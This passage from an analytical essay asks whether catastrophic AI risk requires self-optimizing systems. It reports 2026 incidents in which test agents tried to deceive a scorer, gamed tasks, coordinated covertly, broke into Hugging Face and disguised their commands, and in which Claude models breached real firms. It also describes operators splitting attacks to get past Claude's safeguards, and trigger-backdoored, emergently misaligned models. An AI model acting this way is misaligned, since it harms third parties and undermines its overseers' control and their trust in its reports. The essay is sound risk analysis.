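bits of information about what the designer really wants. *D* measures how much better the agent has to do than it would by pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. To find *p*, take any one specific outcome and ask how likely it is that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such figure for any outcome is *p*.

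Dividing by *p* accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, it's no use telling the agent about a single good one. The designer has to rank roughly a million safe outcomes above the unsafe ones, so that the best-ranked attainable outcome is safe.

Suppose that an arbitrary objective scores 0.001 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, after allowing for variation in the results, and that anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe. *D* is then 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A large company might be able to collect that much information about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues suggest that in their coding example, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need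 to specify millions or billions of outcomes. That is more information than anyone could supply. The theorem is therefore alarming only if safe futures are extremely rare and any particular one is very hard to reach, and nobody has measured either.

The third condition is also unrealistic, since someone who learns that people dislike one kind of poisoning can infer that they dislike others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem that allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and they argue that the required information would usually still be enormous. This argument assumes that outcomes within a group are almost equally attainable. If a group could be as broad as "everyone is alive and free", a capable agent could bring about some outcome in it in almost any environment, and *p* would be close to 1. The main open question is therefore how well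 AI systems generalise from what people tell them, which the theorem does not address.

#### Level of ability and source of ability

The proof's only assumption about the agent's ability is that the agent knows its environment and chooses the best plan. The proof is the same whether engineers trained the agent to that level or it got there by rewriting itself. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view that the level of ability matters, whatever its source.

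Limiting how strongly an agent optimizes its objective can make it both safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the agent close to harmless behaviour. They prove that, even with very little information about the designer's wishes, some objective and some strength of penalty produce better results than the harmless behaviour would. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some harmless policies are better than others in the real environment. But the proof doesn't show how to find a suitable limit, and it wouldn't help a company detect that it had allowed too much optimization.

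Their other proposal is a problem for the restriction. They think the danger comes partly from a fixed objective, and might be smaller if the agent kept updating its objective after release as it observed people and asked them questions. Such learning would bring its own dangers, as with CodeBot, which learned from its users that giving in satisfied them. Still, a rule that treated every change after release as a step towards apocalypse could discourage a safety measure.

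The theorem doesn't show that current chatbots are dangerous. Marklund and colleagues note that companies usually stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen weights, so the model is not explicitly maximising any objective while in use. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when frozen systems are safe.

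### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could permanently lose control without a rebellion, a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Voters and consumers push for what they want, but even a ruler who ignored them would need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, that need would disappear, and people might lose much of their influence.

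Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because many strangers earn money by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyers have earned money from their own work. If companies replaced most workers with AI, wages would stop being most people's source of income, and producers would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. This could happen without any executive wanting it, because a company that kept humans in charge out of principle might lose to one that did not.

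Something similar could happen to governments. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Rulers know that soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that restraint. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain what the existing law means.

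Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may remain comfortable, and even grow richer, while losing their say over what happens. In the absolute version, AI-driven activity makes land, energy and raw materials so expensive that some people can't meet their basic needs. Even the relative version would be apocalyptic if the loss of control were permanent, though nobody might be able to say when it happened.

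#### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

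Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to withstand a shock it could once have absorbed.

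The collapse Kasirzadeh describes needs a trigger, whereas the decline Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue through years of economic growth. Their account also requires more capable AI, able to replace people in almost all kinds of work, including decisions about investment and policy. Today's models have not shown they can do that. Many of Kasirzadeh's disruptions involve wider use of abilities that already exist, sometimes deliberately for harm. But she has to explain why a weakened society could not recover, since people have rebuilt after wars and depressions that damaged several institutions at once.

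#### Whether accident and malevolence cover every case

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. Gradual disempowerment is an accident if "accident" means any harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Under that definition, accident and malevolence cover every case, but only because everything unintended counts as an accident.

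In ordinary use, an accident involves a fault, such as a broken sensor or a misaligned agent, that an investigator can look for and an engineer can fix. When a hundred companies each replace their staff with AI that works perfectly, there may be no such fault. The executives intended to replace the staff and may even have foreseen the wider harm, but they did not act in order to cause it, just as drivers know about exhaust fumes but do not drive to produce them. The harm is then neither an accident in the ordinary sense nor malicious.

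The usual regulatory remedies for accidents would miss this kind of harm. A test before release checks whether a model does something dangerous, and here each model might pass. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, society would have to do much of the work of managing this risk after release, through how it adopts AI and meets the needs of people who lose their livelihoods. A rule that exempted fixed-weight models would not affect this process, and neither would many rules that covered them.

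#### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says that such scenarios leave out most of what people would do. He observes that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that reinforces the risks, so in their scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that societies reflect on what is happening to them, that organised groups fight over new technology, and that trends can reverse.

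Jedlička adds that people act on their beliefs about a situation as well as on the situation itself. Customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their influence might resist long before it could. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity". It might stop gradual disempowerment, but it might also produce serious conflict.

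Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that the usual remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would have an income but depend on the government for it, and the government would have one less reason to listen to them. Companies could also spend their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

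That reply explains how resistance could fail, without showing that it would. Citizens could still vote and strike during the change, and their votes and strikes would have the most effect at the beginning, when AI had replaced few of them. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is the default. It gives less support to the restriction, because his reasons for expecting resistance don't depend on whether AI systems improve themselves. He also criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model, in which AI reaches a technological singularity through recursive self-improvement, for the same neglect of outside disruption.

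### More ability and self-optimization

A defender of the restriction can fairly say that many of these scenarios require more ability than today's models have. But requiring more ability is different from requiring self-optimization, as two imaginary bans show.

Suppose first that governments stopped companies from training models more capable than today's but let them keep selling existing ones. Carlsmith's scenario could not occur if present models fall short of his conditions, and AI would probably not fully replace human workers. An error in a nuclear warning system would be just as dangerous as it is now. Companies could run more copies of their models and connect them to more of the economy, so some of Kasirzadeh's disruptions could continue to accumulate for years.

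Suppose instead that governments banned AI systems from changing themselves or helping to build their successors, but let human researchers continue. All of the routes would remain open. Progress would probably be slower, which would give people more time to respond, and researchers might get stuck before they reached the level Carlsmith had in mind. But they could also reach it, and a model they trained by hand to that level would be as capable as one that had trained itself.

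If the second ban lowered the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 30% and changed nothing else, his estimate of the total risk would fall from 5.1% to about 2.4%. That reduction would be well worth having, and the extra time might also lower the probabilities of his later premises. But self-optimization would then contribute to the risk without being necessary for it. The necessity thesis holds only if the ban would reduce the first premise's probability to practically zero, and nothing in the record of human-led progress since GPT-4 supports a figure that low.

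## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computer systems that their developers had not authorised them to enter. These cases test Tayyar Madabushi's argument that a model which cannot acquire new skills stays predictable and controllable. They are weaker evidence about whether apocalyptic risks require self-optimizing systems, because the harm was far from apocalyptic.

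### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines the agents' conduct.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve secret data from a target program. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and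 to work with other agents and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared internal store of software packages. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

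The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret data without attacking the target program. But the reasoning they wrote as they worked shows they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. One agent, which had an unusually large computing budget, organised much of this work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

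The agents hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive, since many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they had calculated.

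The attack began on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. They went from a single server process to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code under a misleadingly innocent description, but nobody accepted it.

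#### How it ended

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

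On 19 July, OpenAI began to uncover its part in the attack when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its internal network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them after the break-in. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

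Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had found a new weakness by the next day.

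#### How far to trust the accounts

The METR investigation is valuable because OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its own report came out. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of their questions and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had disguised, although all those the investigators found were small tests.

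They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted investigations of such incidents to cover both questions and expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### What changed while the agents were working

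OpenAI calls the July runs evaluations and does not say explicitly whether the weights stayed fixed. They probably did, because testing a model does not ordinarily change its weights. But the agents still adapted, each responding to what it discovered during its own session. The message board also gave them a lasting memory that no one had designed. When the agent that started the board met another with the same task and more of its budget left, it passed on a file of its findings so that the second agent could continue the work without repeating it.

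Wijk and colleagues think that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some agents ran experiments for the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. On 19 July, after the attack, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

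A few agents also altered the software that carried out their commands, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. This is a borderline case of self-rewriting. The agents changed part of their own harness, but they did it to hide their actions, and the change did not make them better at their tasks.

Training had shaped the agents before the test began. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and shared information they were not supposed to share. OpenAI ran this training, so it does not count as self-optimization in any of the five senses, but nobody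 at OpenAI had chosen to teach the model these habits.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, puts the number of affected runs at six, or about one in 23,500.

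The earliest breach happened in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches.

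These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had asked the models to attack targets that were supposed to be fictional, but a mistake in the test setup left the models connected to the real internet. A model is still at fault if it continues after seeing evidence that its target is real, and Paganini notes that the three models behaved differently once there was such evidence. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the METR report on LessWrong, describes one that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

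### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI had another incident two months after the July attack. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. The incident was much smaller than the attack, but it happened after the company had begun to strengthen its controls.

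| Case | Status of the system | Were its weights changing? | Senses of self-optimization present |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May | In training | Yes, through OpenAI's training | Session adaptation; lasting memory, through notes left for other agents |
| Hugging Face attack, July | Under test; one of the two models was also public, with more safeguards | Not stated outright; probably not, as these were evaluations | Session adaptation; lasting memory, through the message board; borderline self-rewriting |
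| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Under test | Probably not, as these were evaluations | Session adaptation at least |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | In training | Presumably, through OpenAI's training | Session adaptation at least |

None of these systems was in public use at the time. As far as the accounts show, no case in the table involved a model that updated its own weights or built its successor.

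### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, proposed three degrees. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, but still possible to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

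The degrees depend on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. To compare events, Stix and colleagues used estimated economic cost as a stand-in for both. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were specific enough for a cost estimate. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They stress that none of their boundaries is exact.

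Their chart gives each event a score of

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion),

so that an event costing $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. An incident that cost $14 million would score about 48, which looks fairly close to the threshold on the chart even though the cost is a hundred times smaller.

All four cases in the table are deviations. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious, and OpenAI's report does not estimate its cost. Both companies had to investigate, replace credentials and repair or rebuild systems, and OpenAI lost the use of a research model. These costs seem unlikely to reach $1.4 billion. The attack was more persistent than the word "deviation" suggests, because OpenAI's first repair failed within two days and agents regained administrator access on 19 July. But people at Hugging Face could shut the agents out, and people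 at OpenAI could stop the model.

Other definitions of loss of control would classify the attack differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that a model that cheats on a test could already meet this definition, so the July agents would easily qualify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves the term for situations where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and none of the cases meets that standard.

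### Unpredictable behaviour from fixed weights

OpenAI did not expect its isolated agents to organise themselves and attack another company. If the weights were fixed during the test, as seems likely, the attack counts against Tayyar Madabushi's original argument, because a model can surprise the people who trained it without continuing to update its weights. The later version of the argument excludes agents, so the attack does not count against it.

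A defender of the restriction could reasonably describe the agents as self-optimizing, because the message board let them build on one another's discoveries. But if lasting memory counts as self-optimization, the fixity thesis is already false. The attack also suggests that agents able to write to a shared store can improvise such a memory even in a system designed without one. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

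A defender of the claim might point instead to training, where the agents learned to cheat and to communicate without authorisation. That learning was over before the test began. Every fixed-weight model has been trained, and a company could release one without discovering what it had learned.

The attack also weakens one objection to Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of AI copies, which is that the copies might lack a common goal and a way to coordinate undetected. Hundreds of agents found both within three days, although they sometimes duplicated work or got into conflicts. They were willing to hurt their own chances to help the group. This doesn't fit an AI that protects itself above all, but it made the group harder to predict from any single agent's behaviour.

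### How far the cases were from catastrophe

The agents' goal was only to pass a test, and nothing in the two reports suggests that they sought power for its own sake. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune said that the agent he had tracked "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. According to Omohundro's argument about drives, a system with a modest goal may still collect passwords and access as a means to it. But an agent whose goal is a better score has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over, and collecting passwords to pass a test is very far from disempowering humanity.

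The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, unintentionally set impossible tasks, and given some agents far more computing time than its customers get. In its preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Independent researchers would need to confirm that figure. If it is right, it is good evidence that ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol face much less risk of this kind. It is less reassuring about models that companies use internally, which may run with fewer safeguards and before anyone outside has examined them.

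People did stop the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations discover and correct such failures while the harm is still limited. But they had some luck, because most of the agents had stopped for unknown reasons before Hugging Face shut out the rest. Gruetzemacher argues that people must remove the source of a threat before they relax the measures that contain it, or the threat will return. OpenAI took this risk when it fixed the weaknesses it knew about on 6 July and then resumed testing with agents that were still inclined to look for others.

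One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Carlsmith had seen such warnings as a reason for hope, and this one had some effect. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to find its own breaches, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic paused some training and strengthened its security. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

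Whether the next incident is as small will depend partly on how capable the agents are. The National Law Review cites the head of a leading AI laboratory, who warned that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic harm. This is a forecast, and it leaves open how the agents would become more capable. OpenAI's ordinary training had already made the research model capable enough to break into a well-defended company.

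## Malevolence: people who use AI to do harm, and AI that aims at harm

In cases of malevolence, either a person using an AI system or the AI itself intends the harm. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to harm the companies their models entered. A person with harmful plans needs only the ability to carry them out, while an AI would need both harmful aims and the ability to act on them, so the restriction needs a separate test for each case.

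### What a person gains from a fixed model

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an early demonstration of misuse. For a talk at an arms-control conference, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to search for new medicines, changed its software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, the software had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

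People changed what the software was searching for, and it could do the new task without improving itself. The danger in such a case depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the means they already had. A model can give a great deal of uplift without learning anything after its release, and constant learning does not guarantee any uplift.

The demonstration also shows why uplift is hard to judge from a model's output. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn’t already have enough of them". A list of poisons is little help to someone who could look one up in a library but could not make it. The researchers had already answered part of this objection by warning that many companies make molecules to order and that regulators check few of the orders. Whether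 AI gives uplift therefore depends on which step is holding people back, and finding that step requires an experiment with people.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a stocked laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how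 to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate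 reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success.

The participants' habits suggest why the uplift was small. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the hardest task, and novices would have struggled to notice these errors. Participants who used the models more did not do better.

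The experiment was easier than a real attempt in one important way, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result is good evidence that those chatbots did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from 2026, since a biologist can recognise the model's mistakes.

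### Practice attacks on computer networks

A cyberattack requires no cell cultures and few materials, so one would expect AI to give attackers more uplift there than in biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this with cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

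In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of a cyber range by an AI model. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

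A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the first network in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved at another stage of training. AISI points out that a new checkpoint can change AISI's estimates without a new model release.

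Spending more on computing can also produce better results from the same weights. Each attempt had a limit on how much text the model could process and produce. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the two ranges, finds that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, and found no point at which the gains stopped. Going from one million units of text to ten million would therefore help about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million. A well-funded attacker can thus get more from a fixed-weight model than its developer did in testing, even though the model has learned nothing.

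AISI ran its tests on networks with no defenders and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. It also placed the models inside the test networks and told them to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once someone has given it access, but says it cannot tell how the model would fare against a well-defended company.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

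Some attackers have already used AI against defended targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

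The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A program assigned these tasks to copies of Claude, collected the results and kept a record of progress, so an attack could resume days later. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

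Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If the operators would otherwise have done all of it themselves, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented findings, including passwords that did not work, and people had to check what it reported. Outsiders cannot easily check the percentages, which Anthropic inferred from its own records without being able to see what else the attackers were using.

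By the following year, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, criminals, activists and state agencies had all adopted this method. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how well they organise AI agents rather than for their technical skill.

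One Russian espionage group came close to a self-improving operation. Its AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malicious software, then rewrote the software until the products missed it. This improved the malicious software, not Claude. People edited the stored instructions that guided the agents, so this was at most a case of lasting memory. The attacks were effective because Claude was already good at programming when the group gained access to it.

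### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies set thresholds of dangerous ability and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. For chemical and biological weapons, the results have become less reassuring. Anthropic's September report says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about today's models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity.

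A company that sets its own threshold and runs its own tests has reasons to play down a danger, and sometimes reasons to advertise how powerful its product is. These findings still deserve serious attention, because the companies have stronger evidence about their models than anyone else, and they must restrict a product they want to sell if they find it dangerous.

Anthropic's report also includes five cases of biological research with possible military uses, all involving working scientists in regions where the company does not offer its services. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's filters had blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used older and weaker ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on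 viruses related to smallpox.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are important because trained scientists routinely do the laboratory work that the novices in Hong's trial struggled with. For someone who already has the skills and a laboratory, help with planning and analysis may save the most time, but no trial has measured how much it saves.

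### Models that other people retrain

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They might teach it to stop refusing certain requests, or to do a particular job better. The model has not changed itself, so it is not self-optimizing in any of the five senses, but it may behave very differently from the version its developer tested.

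Barez's argument that tests can expire also applies to published models, because thousands of strangers can train them and the developer may never see the results. A law exempting models that do not change themselves would exempt the original file and could easily miss every version people made from it.

Experiments by Bigoulaeva and colleagues on small models suggest that inexpensive fine-tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. Adding a substantial new ability would take good data and more computing power, which a state or a large company could afford but a lone attacker might not. Removing a model's refusals is much easier, and may be all the attacker needs if the knowledge is already in the weights.

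Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the weights private, but the abilities may still spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of another. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised attempts by seven laboratories based in China to distil Claude, often through networks of fake accounts. A model trained this way might acquire some of Claude's abilities without the filters that Anthropic runs alongside Claude.

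Attackers can also go elsewhere when one company refuses to help. In another of Anthropic's cases, the developer of a platform for life scientists built a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models if Claude was likely to reject them. Strong safeguards on one model are therefore of limited use while a similarly capable model has weak ones. In all of these routes to misuse, people do the adapting.

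### Hostile answers after a narrow lesson

An AI that itself aimed at harm would be malevolent in the second sense. The most striking evidence for this possibility comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* after a first version in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely did this, and the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

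The training also affected answers unrelated to code. Nature Asia reports that on a selected set of such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model responded that AI should enslave humanity. It also sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia notes that they also found it in Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

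A control experiment suggests that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025 version) reports that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A plausible explanation is that the model learned more from the situation than from the code. Giving a student the flawed example she asked for is helpful, but secretly putting the same flaw in a customer's program betrays him. A model trained on many such betrayals may answer other questions as a treacherous assistant would.

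In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The models then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong with it. This weakens the premise that people can discover in time what a model will do, even when its weights have stopped changing.

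#### What the answers show about intention

Betley and colleagues call the models' outputs "misalignment", and a supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* justifies the word by saying that the outputs are clearly not aligned with human values. That use of the word is reasonable, but it falls far short of showing that a model has the goal of enslaving anybody.

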